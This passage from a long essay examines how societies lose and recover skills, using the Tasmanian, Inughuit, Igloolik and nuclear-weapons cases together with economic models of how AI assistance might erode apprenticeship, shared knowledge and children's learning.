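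Henrich, Boyd and colleagues give a better answer in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply published later in 2016. They argue that people first learn from their parents and later copy someone else if that person is clearly more skilled. For example, the Aka, foragers in central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but the same study reports that young men learned to hunt elephants from great hunters. In another study in the Congo Basin, adults' food taboos did not match their parents' because the adults had changed them after the age of 20. If Henrich and colleagues are right, the model needs only some learners to copy skilled people some of the time. Experiments with children and adults also suggest that people prefer to copy those who do well.

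Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model treats people's skill as fixed once they have copied it, although people improve with practice. A community that has lost its best net-makers could spend more time learning to make nets. It also might not give up nets as its skill declined. In their example, a disease kills some members of a fishing community, and the survivors catch 90 fish a day with nets instead of 100. They might keep using nets because there are fewer people to feed, or they might trade for food or store more of it.

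Henrich and colleagues reply that many tools stop working altogether when people lose part of the knowledge behind them. If nobody can make a bowstring, the bow is useless, and so is what people know about arrows. This seems right for bows, but writing is more like the fishing nets, because a clumsy letter can still get a boiler repaired. In other cases a small loss may be serious. Someone who can do everything in a contract dispute except spot the clause that matters may be no better off than someone who can't read the contract.

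Researchers also disagree about what makes a skill complex. Henrich considers a skill complex if people find it hard to copy. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, note that many models link population to cultural gains and losses but define complexity differently, for example by the number of parts a tool has. According to Vaesen and colleagues, if complexity depends on how the parts of a skill affect each other, population is linked to these gains and losses only under some conditions. Henrich and colleagues answer that even then, larger populations do better when people copy the best. The dispute matters for AI because a skill with many parts can be easy to learn, while one with few parts, such as judging whether an argument is good, can take years.

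### Whether Tasmanians lost their most difficult skills

Vaesen and colleagues' strongest objection is that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that they are easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. Tasmanians stopped making them probably about 4,000 years ago, but still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters, bark canoes and certain stone tools that were harder to produce. They also mined and traded ochre, held funeral rituals and passed on a large body of songs, dances and stories. If a society loses its hardest skills first, as Henrich's model predicts, making bone points should have been among the last skills Tasmanians lost.

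Vaesen and colleagues call the Tasmanians' canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull while swimming. Each description may be accurate for a different time or place.

Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, reasoning that little in the theory depends on one example. They did say that bone tools should be considered together with everything people used them for. A bone point is easy to make, but sewing a close-fitting cloak with it may not be, and people who no longer sewed would have had less need of the points. That would make the loss of bone points consistent with the model, but nobody has found the cloaks. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that populations lose their most difficult skills first, though the record is good evidence that people stopped making bone tools.

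### Other populations, large and small

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) looked for the same effect by comparing Pacific islands around the time of early contact with Europeans. Islands with smaller populations had simpler tools for fishing and gathering food from the sea. Islands suit this test because the sea limits how many people an islander can learn from, but the sample had only ten groups.

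Henrich also cites W. H. R. Rivers, who argued in 1912 that people on several islands in Oceania had lost the ability to make canoes, bows and arrows, or pottery. The ancestors of the Torres Islanders, in the far north of Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but in Rivers's time the islanders had only flimsy bamboo catamarans that were useless for fishing. On the neighbouring Banks Islands, people had stopped making canoes but had since begun again. Islanders surely needed good canoes and had the materials, so this looks like the loss of a skill that people still wanted. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is too sketchy to favour any one explanation.

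On continents the results are mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones, as the population theory predicts. But when Vaesen and colleagues, including Collard, later reviewed eight studies that tested the theory against at least one rival explanation, only two supported it, and both were about people who farmed. Most of the other six linked complex tools to environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source will fail.

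Henrich and colleagues object that several of those six studies reuse much the same data and that one contains no test at all. They also say that the studies should measure how many people learn from each other, not how many live in one group. In the western United States, for example, researchers had treated nine groups of Shoshone as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and gathered for yearly rituals. The population figures are also unreliable. The source that most of these studies used agreed with an older review of census estimates for only one of 15 Californian and nearby groups. It gave the North Foothills Yokuts 360 people, while the review gave them 3,900.

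These faults are serious enough that they could easily hide a real effect. But if researchers can explain away any negative result by saying that the groups were in contact, no result could ever count against the theory. To test it fairly, researchers would need to choose a measure of contact before looking at the tools.

Newer work has not ended the disagreement. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that in several surveys of hunter-gatherers, environmental risk predicted the complexity of tools better than population density did. This counts against Henrich's explanation, since the Tasmanians were hunter-gatherers. The finding matters less for modern schoolchildren, who don't closely resemble hunter-gatherers or farmers.

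### Experiments on group size and skill

Experiments can control who learns from whom. Maxime Derex and co-workers (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of two to sixteen. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead, which earned a little, and a complicated fishing net, which could earn much more. Small groups were much more likely than large ones to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead.

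Michael Muthukrishna and co-workers had ten successive "generations" of volunteers learn either to tie a set of knots or to copy a picture with unfamiliar software. Some volunteers could learn from one member of the previous generation and others from five, and those with five teachers became more skilled. They were not forced to copy the best teacher, which answers part of Vaesen and colleagues' criticism.

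Henrich and colleagues describe these and other experiments as consistent support for the theory. The group is not neutral, since it includes Derex and Muthukrishna. They mention one study, by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen, that found no link between group size and skill, and they think the difficulty of the task explains that result. This is plausible, because in the model an easy skill needs few learners.

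Because the model depends on the logarithm of N, going from two people to sixteen should have the same effect as going from 1,000 to 8,000. The experiments are therefore more relevant to large populations than they look. But the volunteers had only a short time to learn something they had never seen and would never need again. They couldn't go home and practise, as a net-maker or a pupil could, so the experiments don't test the objection about practice.

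Adrian Bell estimated α and β by measuring the skill of women in Tonga who were learning a weaving technique new to them. He found that a loss of skill was quite plausible if the teachers were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after contact with Europeans, and the teachers were working from a reconstruction based on an old museum piece. Bell's estimates of α and β are among the few for any real skill.

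Together, the experiments give good reason to think a skill can decline when learners have too few people to learn from. They do not show that this happened in Tasmania, or how many people it takes to maintain any modern skill.

### An illustration with AI

Nobody has measured α and β for writing, so these numbers are invented to show how the model behaves. Suppose a country has a million adults and learning to write very well has an α/β ratio of 10. The country then needs about 12,400 people who practise writing, or 1.2% of adults, to keep the skill from declining. If AI assistants led 95% of adults to stop writing, the skill would still improve from one generation to the next among the remaining 50,000.

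If only 5,000 writers carried on, their average skill would fall by 0.91β each generation. The average writer would then be about as good as a 25th-percentile writer from the generation before.

In the model, most people could stop writing without endangering the skill, although most children would then grow up unable to write. The model is much more sensitive to how well people learn. Suppose that those 50,000 people had also used AI for much of their homework, so that they copied good writers less accurately and the ratio rose from 10 to 12. Maintaining the skill would then take about 91,000 people, so theirs would begin to decline. Above a ratio of about 14.4, even a million learners would not be enough. Tests of how well people write without AI could detect this decline, but counting how many people still write would not.

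The trials and the Chinese exam data suggest that getting answers from AI can reduce how much students learn. That would mean a higher α in the model. The change from 10 to 12 is still a guess, since nobody knows how to convert a lower exam mark into these units.

A guided tutor could do the opposite and reduce α by noticing mistakes that a busy teacher would miss. But it might also reduce β if it taught every child the same way. Suppose the tutor cut α from 10 to 8 and β from 1 to 0.5. The ratio of α to β would rise from 10 to 16, and the skill would decline even though each child copied good writing more accurately. In the model, a population needs some learners to try odd things because occasionally one of them turns out to be an improvement.

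Differences between groups may also matter. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) presents a model in which separate populations develop their own skills and produce further innovations when people move between them and combine what they know. This is another reason to worry about every child learning to write from the same assistant, though an assistant could also show a child in Ohio how people write in Lagos.

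### What the model leaves out

In Henrich's model, each generation can learn only from the generation before it, so losses add up. If learners could always copy the most skilled person who had ever lived, average skill might fall once, but it would not keep falling. Books and recordings already make this partly possible. An AI could do more by showing a child each step of a good revision and explaining it, and it would not get worse at this when people did. A society with such a teacher would be much less likely to lose skills than Tasmania was, if the teacher could also pass on tacit knowledge.

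The model also has no specialists. Vaesen and colleagues point out that when people specialise, fewer of them learn each skill, but those who do can spend more time on it. Two thousand professional writers might preserve more skill than 20,000 people who write occasionally. This supports the view that a minority can preserve a skill for everyone else, provided that beginners can join them.

The most important omission from Henrich's model is the motive to learn. The model takes the number of learners, N, as given and assumes that everyone tries to copy the best person they can find. In his account of Tasmania, the rising sea fixed N. Stuart Russell fears that children will stop trying because a machine can do the work, so he is worried about what determines N. The loss of skill and the loss of motive could make each other worse, because an assistant looks better by comparison as human writing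 declines. Economists have begun to model junior workers' decisions about whether to learn.

We can't learn from Tasmania how people behave when a machine offers to do everything, whichever account of what happened there is right. The case is closer to AI if Vanderwal and Allen are right, because then people gave up skills that had stopped being worth the trouble. Even so, later generations might have had reason to want those skills. If Tasmanians had once fished and Henrich is right about why they later refused fish, those who turned down the Europeans' catch had never had a chance to develop a taste for fish. Their refusal, like the daughter's contentment, would be weak evidence that nothing valuable had been lost.

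## Whether beginners still become experts when AI does their work

People learn much of their trade after they leave school, by doing simple work for an expert. Suppose the daughter joins a law firm at twenty-three. In her first year she reads contracts and marks anything unusual, and a partner corrects her. If the firm gives this work to an AI, its clients may get answers sooner, but she may never learn what the partner knows. Economists' models of this problem show what could happen and why, but not how likely it is.

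### How juniors pay for their training

An expert's knowledge is largely tacit. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) gives the example of investment banking. Filling in a financial model is routine, but choosing the right model and noticing anomalies take judgement, which junior bankers pick up by working with senior ones. He also cites a study by Emanuel and co-workers of a large American company, where younger software engineers got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code.

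The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm has little reason to pay for this teaching if workers can take the skills to a rival. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms get around this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. Once an AI reviews the contracts, the lawyer no longer brings in that money, and the firm has less reason to hire her.

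In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model how AI affects apprenticeships. AI makes a beginner's simple work less valuable, but it may also make a fully trained person more productive, and so make training more worthwhile. The outcome depends on the ratio of what a trained person produces with AI to what the AI produces alone. If that ratio is above about 2.72 (the mathematical constant *e*), apprenticeships stay at least as profitable as they were before AI. For example, if the AI alone produced work worth $100,000 a year, a trained lawyer using it would have to produce work worth about $272,000. Below that ratio, training gets shorter because the expert has less knowledge left to sell, and further advances in AI could end apprenticeship. In another version of the paper, Garicano and Rayo compare the trained person with a novice who knows just enough to outperform the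 AI, rather than with the AI alone.

### The same number of jobs, but worse teachers

Ide shows that automation could harm training even if every beginner still finds a job. In his model, people work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up as skilled as that expert. Novices have no savings, and they can't borrow to pay for a good mentor, because a lender couldn't verify what they had learned or repossess it. They can accept low wages, but not wages below zero, so they have to compensate the mentor through their work. This may be one reason junior bankers put up with 100-hour weeks.

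Suppose six novices will each become as skilled as their mentor, and there are two mentors, one with a skill of 10 and the other with a skill of 5. The better mentor needs five novices for routine work, and the sixth goes to the weaker mentor, so the novices' average skill as experts is (5 × 10 + 1 × 5) / 6, or 9.2. If an AI takes over so much of the routine work that the better mentor needs only two novices, the other four go to the weaker mentor, and the average falls to (2 × 10 + 4 × 5) / 6, or 6.7. All six still have jobs, but on average they will be worse mentors themselves.

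Output rises at first, because the machines do routine work better than novices, and because the best experts need fewer novices, which frees some to help weaker experts start projects of their own. But growth slows as each expert takes on fewer novices. In the long run, output is multiplied by n^θ each generation, where n is the number of novices per expert and θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptionally skilled experts are more common. Ide gives an example with invented values, where θ is 0.5 and automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth then falls from 30% to about 10% per generation. His formula gives an immediate 68% jump in output, but three generations later output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines, and it falls further behind after that.

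The better mentor could keep all five novices, but she has little reason to, because she benefits only from the work they do for her now and gets no share of what they earn later. They would pay to stay if they could, but they can offer only routine work, which the machine does better. Ide concludes that experts may automate more than is good for society if people give enough weight to future incomes.

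AI could also have the opposite effect. If it saves the better mentor enough time, she could run three projects at once with two novices on each. All six would learn from her, and average skill in the next generation would be 10, higher than before AI. Ide thinks this is possible if machines are much more productive than novices and need much less supervision. It won't happen if the AI is only slightly better than a novice, or if the mentor spends most of her time checking the work novices still do. He also finds that automating tasks novices learn nothing from does no harm, and that technologies that create new work for novices speed up growth. A mentor with two novices might also teach each of them better than she could teach five.

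Some evidence suggests that a first job has lasting effects. Ide cites Oyer's finding that economists who looked for their first academic post when universities were hiring little started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive in research for years afterwards. In Spain, Arellano-Bover found that people who happened to start at larger firms went on to earn more, partly, it seems, because they learned more there. These studies support Ide's assumption that where people start matters, but they don't show that AI is sending beginners to worse mentors.

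### What hiring data show

Most studies find a relative decline in young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI. In Ide's summary, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a relative decline of 16% among early-career workers in highly exposed occupations. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

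Other results are mixed. Johnston and Makridis found that young workers gained jobs and pay as AI spread, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues think their data may not be detailed enough. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI seemed to displace young people in office work while helping those in production. Many Danish workers adopted chatbots, with little measurable effect on earnings. The studies that found declines adjusted for several other economic trends, but firms that choose to adopt AI may differ from the rest in ways the researchers can't see. The relative declines may also reflect slower hiring rather than dismissals.

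Even perfect employment figures would not show how much skill juniors are acquiring. In the example of the six novices, employment is six before and after the AI arrives. To see the change, researchers would have to know whom each novice worked for, and Ide notes that the studies do not yet follow young workers to their next jobs. He mentions press reports that some graduates are going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. (A small firm is not necessarily a worse place to learn.)

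Job losses could also exaggerate how much knowledge is being lost. If a bank stops hiring people to copy figures from one spreadsheet to another, employment falls but little knowledge is lost. But a junior can also keep her job and learn less in it, as Shen and Tamkin's experiment with software developers suggests. A better study would record how juniors use AI and which experts they work with, then test the juniors without AI a few years later.

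### When people stop adding to what everyone knows

A beginner also learns from what thousands of strangers have worked out and shared. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, argue that AI could reduce this shared knowledge even while it improves each person's decisions.

Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes general knowledge from knowledge of one's own situation. Its example is investing, where people need to understand stocks and bonds but also how much risk they can bear themselves. People usually learn both kinds at once, and in doing so they add a little to what everyone knows. A software engineer who tracks down a rare fault mainly wants to get her own system working, but if she posts the solution online, other engineers can use it, even though nobody pays her for sharing it.

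In the model, AI gives people good advice about their own situation, so they make less effort to work things out. Each of them is better off at first. But general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and it shrinks when people put less effort into renewing it. People need general knowledge to use what they learn about their own case, so their effort becomes less worthwhile as it shrinks. They then make even less effort, and general knowledge shrinks further.

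How far this goes depends on the elasticity of effort, written ε (epsilon), which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for effort falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third.

Acemoglu and colleagues derive the threshold of ε = 4 from what happens when little shared knowledge is left. If X is the amount left, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X^(ε/2). Suppose people are making just enough effort to maintain X, and then X halves. The effort needed falls to a quarter of what it was. If ε is 2, people's effort only halves, so knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero.

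When elasticity is below 4, a more accurate AI reduces shared knowledge but never eliminates it. Above 4, a society with plenty of shared knowledge can keep it as long as the AI is not too accurate. Once the AI passes a certain accuracy, shared knowledge collapses no matter how much the society started with. Because of these losses, people may be best off with an AI of intermediate accuracy, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider having regulators deliberately make its advice less precise. In the model, better ways of pooling what people have learned always help.

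Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity this all depends on. They expect it to vary a lot. Doctors and lawyers have licences, reputations and the risk of being sued to keep them working at what they know, while people whose effort nobody monitors may give it up much more easily. This is a strong objection to treating the collapse as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the elasticity is low.

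This elasticity would be hard to measure. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams' contributions to public knowledge before and after they get AI, using teams that get it at different times. They admit that this would measure contributions, not how much effort people choose to make. They also define elasticity as how sharply effort falls when AI becomes more accurate, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues relate effort to its reward, so a measurement of one could not be compared directly with the critical value for the other.

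The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. This fits the model, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in places researchers can't see, such as private chats and company documents.

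Kallel and El Louadi also argue that the model wrongly leaves out what AI adds to general knowledge, and cite AlphaFold, an AI whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. This is a fair criticism of the main model, but Acemoglu and colleagues also present an extension in which AI generates knowledge itself and a collapse leaves some general knowledge in place. They say their other conclusions hold as long as what AI generates is not a perfect substitute for human effort. Kallel and El Louadi make a stronger point when they say that no company wants to make its own product less accurate.

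Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, complains that the model has no overlapping generations. Each cohort inherits a stock of public knowledge but has no older people to learn from. Robbins thinks including older people would change the results about when knowledge collapses. They might well slow a collapse, since people who learned a trade before AI can go on teaching it for decades. But the daughter could teach her own grandchildren only if she had learned something to teach them.

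### How the same AI could strengthen or weaken a child's abilities

The novices in Ide's model are all equally able to learn when they start work, and so is each new cohort in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. In *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood*, Wei and Zhou (2026) examine how AI affects that ability while a child is growing up. The child in their model builds up knowledge, discipline (keeping at something difficult) and judgement (spotting errors and weighing claims). In each period of her schooling, she chooses how hard to work, how much to give to an AI and how carefully to check the results. She cares too much about finishing tonight's homework, especially when she is young.

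Wei and Zhou assume that AI use up to a limit supports a beginner's work and adds to her knowledge, though not to her discipline or judgement. Any use beyond the limit replaces her work and reduces all three. The limit rises with her effort and with what they call governance, which includes supervision at home, family rules about AI and teachers who ask her to show her working.

For example, suppose a girl works on an essay herself for 20 minutes and uses AI for 30. In a well-supervised home, AI might help her learn for up to two minutes per minute of her own work. That limit would be 40 minutes, so all 30 would help. In a home with little supervision, the limit might be half a minute per minute of work, or 10 minutes, and the other 20 would hinder her learning. If she did no work herself, the limit would be zero in either home.

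They also assume that discipline makes later effort easier, that early knowledge makes later effort more productive, and that discipline is easier to build or damage in younger children. For example, a child who is not fluent in arithmetic learns less from an hour of algebra. They think later learning depends on earlier knowledge most in mathematics, less in writing and least in history.

In their main result, the long-run loss from letting AI replace a child's work has two parts: the discipline she loses at the time, and everything she later learns less well because she lacks the foundations. The loss is greater the younger she is, since her discipline is more easily damaged and she has more schooling ahead that depends on what she missed. Under some further conditions, access to AI makes children better off if governance is above a certain level and worse off if it is below. That level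 rises as AI becomes more capable. Giving every child the same assistant could therefore widen the differences between them.

Much of this follows from the assumptions. Wei and Zhou cite psychological research showing that people remember much more of what they produce themselves than of what they only read. This is good evidence that a child who skips practice misses out on learning, but it doesn't show that using AI destroys discipline she already has. They acknowledge choosing the exact form of the damage for convenience. The result about governance is also close to an assumption, because governance decides how much AI use counts as harmful. They reply that researchers could measure supervision and family rules separately and test the prediction, which would be well worth doing. The larger losses among younger AI users in the Chinese exam data fit the theory, but if the teachers were right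 to attribute the difference to supervision, it was an effect of governance, not age.

If Wei and Zhou are right, a good mentor may not be enough. Suppose the six novices start their first jobs able to absorb only 70% of what their mentors know. Even if five of them work for the better mentor, the six will reach an average skill of 6.4 as experts. Well-prepared novices average 6.7 with only two of the six working for that mentor. In Henrich's model, the skill would have become harder to copy. A law firm could keep hiring as many juniors as ever and discover the problem only when it needed new partners.

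## Whether a skill can be recovered after a generation has missed it

An adult may be able to learn a skill she missed as a child even if a whole society could not recover it. A law firm that ran out of people fit to be partners could still train some late if it had an older lawyer to teach them, but nobody could teach them if no lawyer anywhere had the skill. The reverse can also happen. If people can only learn a skill when young, a society could recover it by teaching the next children, while the adults who missed it would never catch up.

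### What an adult can still learn

Some abilities have to begin in childhood. Psychologists use the term "sensitive period" for the years when a person learns something much more easily than she will later. Some of the clearest evidence for such a period comes from deaf people learning a first language. Nearly every hearing child is exposed to a language from birth. But as *The impact of early language exposure on the neural system supporting language* explains, 90% to 95% of deaf children have hearing parents, and most of these children do not see a sign language in early childhood. Lip-reading gives them only part of a spoken language.

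Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012), in *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, asked deaf users of British Sign Language (BSL) to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Among those who had started signing by about the age of eight, later starters were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for reading ability and non-verbal intelligence. Among those who had started after eight, starting age made no difference. This group seems to have had English as a first language and may have used it to learn BSL as a second. A late start may therefore do most harm to people who have no earlier language to build on.

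*American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* sums up two decades of research by Mayberry and co-workers, who found that people who learn a first language later do worse in that language and in any they learn afterwards. According to *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals*, a severe delay may leave a person permanently without complex grammar but affects word meanings less. Scientists still disagree about how strictly age limits the learning of a first language.

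People talk to the daughter from birth, so her case is more like that of an adult who never learned to read. In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and co-workers scanned the brains of 63 adults, 22 of whom had learned to read as adults. Those 22 had most of the brain changes found in people who had learned as children, although they generally read less fluently.

Adults can learn to read, but many who try do not succeed. In a 1994 review for the World Bank, Helen Abadzi found that roughly half the adults who joined literacy programmes dropped out, about half of those who finished failed to reach the standard, and about half of those who reached it later lost the skill. About one in eight of those who joined therefore learned to read and kept the ability. The figures are old and come mainly from poor countries, so a rich country with good teachers should do better.

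Adults learn more when they have a use for the skill. In Niger, Jenny Aker and colleagues compared ordinary adult classes in literacy and numeracy with classes that also taught people to use a simple mobile phone. Students in the phone classes scored 0.19 to 0.25 standard deviations higher. They had a reason to practise reading and writing because texting cost less than calling, but a phone with a talking assistant would take that reason away.

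Time is another obstacle. An adult with five spare hours a week would need more than seven years to match the 1,900 hours of writing practice that a child could get in ten years of school. She might need fewer hours, since she already knows what she wants to say, but she would have to fit them around a job and perhaps children of her own.

Most of the skills that AI might replace seem to be ones that adults can still learn, as they can learn reading, rather than ones best learned in childhood, like a first language. People often learn programming, law or bookkeeping well in their twenties. But they already have reading, arithmetic and the habit of study, which someone who had left everything to an AI might lack. It is less clear whether people can learn to judge arguments late, because nobody has studied adults who left all such judgements to a machine as children. Discipline may be the worst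 thing to have missed. Wei and Zhou only assume that it is easiest to damage in young children, but if they are right, the people with the most to catch up on would also find it hardest to keep going.

This complicates the rule suggested by Justice White's opinion in the Amish case, that parents may leave gaps their child can fill as an adult. The rule would let the mother leave out writing if it requires only that a determined adult could learn it later, but probably not if it requires that most adults who try succeed, given the literacy figures.

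### How the Polar Inuit got their kayaks back

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-west Greenland are the best-documented case of a society that lost useful skills and recovered them. Their ancestors came from the west with kayaks and dog sledges by about 1300. But when the explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes wintered there in 1853 and 1861, the Inughuit had no kayaks, bows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance that keeps heat in.

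*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how the Polar Inuit lived after nobody among them knew how to make kayaks, bows or leisters (fishing spears). They could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the fish in their own streams. They still remembered that these tools had existed.

Around 1862, a group of Inuit from Baffin Island in Canada reached the Inughuit. Their leader, Qillarsuaq, had fled north after killing two people, according to *Living in an oasis*. Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018), in *Introducing the North Water*, put the newcomers at about 16, while Hayes had counted only about a hundred Inughuit. One of the migrants was still alive in 1903 and told the explorer Knud Rasmussen, "We taught these people many things." The migrant's list included kayaks, bows, fish spears and tunnel entrances. The migrants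 adopted the Inughuit sledge, which was better than theirs.

The Inughuit took up the tools at once, and their population grew. Boyd and colleagues point out that Inughuit kayaks around 1900 were large and broad, like those of Baffin Island, not small and sleek like those made further south in Greenland. This is good evidence that the Inughuit copied the migrants' design rather than working it out from memory. Qillarsuaq decided to leave after about six years, so much of the teaching probably happened quickly.

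How they lost the skills is less certain. Boyd and colleagues blame an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older, knowledgeable people, who were by custom buried with their belongings. But Hastrup and colleagues write that the tools were already missing when Europeans first met the Inughuit in 1818, and think they were lost during two centuries of isolation. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, re-examined a kayak found in the region in 1921 and obtained a surprisingly recent date for it. They conclude that people there used kayaks until shortly before the colonial period. If the tools had gone by 1818, the epidemic cannot explain the original loss, though it may have killed the last people who remembered any details. The Inughuit would then have done without the tools for at least 44 years.

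The Inughuit might have given the tools up because they no longer needed them, as some archaeologists think Tasmanians did. This seems unlikely for bows. Hastrup and colleagues describe Christian Vibe's climate reconstruction, in which reindeer (the same species as caribou) did well from about 1810 to 1860, and the migrant recalled plenty of reindeer that the Inughuit did not shoot. Kayaks are harder to judge, because little driftwood reaches that coast. Kane abandoned his ship there in 1855, so there may have been more wood by the time the migrants came.

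The Inughuit needed their lost skills and remembered them, but could not recover them until they met people who practised them. Boyd and colleagues find the same pattern among European explorers. In 1846, ice trapped John Franklin's expedition off King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. His ships carried a large library, but every man died, in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs, and survived with his crew. He also had far fewer men to feed, so the comparison exaggerates how much the lessons helped him.

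### Whether written instructions would be enough

Unlike the Inughuit, the Soviet physicists who built an atomic bomb had instructions to follow. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave them a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American design. The Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, they set out only to copy the design, and Stalin gave the work top priority. It still took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original, as Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. Britain also took longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to build it, even with the help of scientists who had worked on the original.

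MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that much of what a weapons designer knows is tacit. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their judgement would be lost even though physics textbooks survived. A later generation would have to reinvent part of the work, and in that qualified sense the world would have "uninvented" the bomb.

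Los Alamos itself shows how much a written account can leave out. By 1943 its physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb well enough to explain it to recruits in five lectures. Robert Oppenheimer, later the laboratory's director, had thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because practical tasks that had looked simple turned out to be hard. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed and found most of the published science, but by 1991, after some fifteen years, it had not built a weapon, partly because it was short of skilled people and partly because Israel had bombed its reactor.

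These histories are weaker evidence than they appear. Most of the programmes also had to produce their own nuclear material, which was a huge job in the war-damaged Soviet Union, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Many of the American designers who stressed their own judgement opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to say that computers could not replace it. MacKenzie answers that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. He also accepts that knowing a thing is possible makes it easier to do again.

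The Soviet Union eventually built an atomic bomb without a skilled teacher. But it had thousands of scientists and engineers and a government willing to pay almost anything, while the Inughuit were about a hundred people who had to spend their days finding food. A large, rich society with good records could probably reinvent most skills if it wanted them badly enough. For writing or algebra, it would start with far more than Fuchs's sketch, since libraries hold millions of good examples and thousands of textbooks.

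No country with nuclear weapons has yet let a whole generation of designers go untrained, so the claim about uninvention is still a prediction. The United States has come closest to testing it, because it has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes scientists there using simulations and decades-old test records to train successors, who must maintain weapons they cannot test. Even the designers who had run tests were pleased if a prediction came within 25% of the result. Their successors can study the old results but cannot check their own predictions against a new test. A student who learned to write by reading thousands of letters but never sent one would have a similar problem.

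### Hunters who navigate by satellite

In Igloolik, an Inuit community in the Canadian Arctic, older hunters find their way by the wind, the shape of snowdrifts, the tides, the stars and the behaviour of animals. Learning to do this takes years of travelling with someone who can. GPS receivers spread there from the 1990s, and elders began to worry that younger hunters relied on them too much. Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* draws on a study by the anthropologist Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs, who observed that a traveller with a receiver can find out where to go without paying any attention to the land. Hunters also used to memorise hundreds of place names, but they need far fewer with a receiver.

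This is never-skilling while the teachers are still alive. The elders can navigate and the receivers work, but some of the young do not learn to navigate. When a receiver freezes or breaks, a young traveller can radio an experienced hunter for help, but some cannot describe where they are because they do not know the place names or the wind direction. People who have missed a skill may therefore know too little to use help from those who have it.

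Most of the evidence is what people in Igloolik told researchers roughly twenty years ago, and nobody seems to have tested how well young and old hunters find their way without a satellite receiver. Snowmobiles arrived before satellite navigation and also changed how people travelled, so the receiver cannot be the only cause of any loss of skill. School also leaves young people with fewer chances to go out with elders.

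The same technology can also preserve what it displaces. Aporta used satellite receivers to record Inuit trails and place names in Igloolik, and later helped build an online atlas of Inuit trails. A young hunter could learn hundreds of names from such records, but she still needs to travel with an elder to learn how a hard drift feels under a sledge in the dark. She can still do that today, so the skill is far easier to recover now than it will be in forty years.

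### What changes if an AI keeps the skill

The Tasmanians had no written record of the skills they lost, and the Inughuit remembered only that theirs had existed. An AI that kept such a skill could correct a beginner's mistakes, so it would be more like the migrants from Baffin Island than like Franklin's library. Unlike a last human expert, it would not grow old and die with the knowledge.

How well this would work depends on the skill. An AI can do the whole job of writing a letter or solving an equation, so it can show a beginner as many examples as she likes. It has never built a kayak or crossed sea ice, and what it can teach about them comes mostly from writing and film, which leave out much of the tacit knowledge. An AI that writes letters well may also not teach letter-writing well. The trials of guided tutors found small or uncertain gains over ordinary practice, and the pupils in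 them had teachers who already knew the subject. No trial has tested whether an AI can teach people a skill that no living person has.

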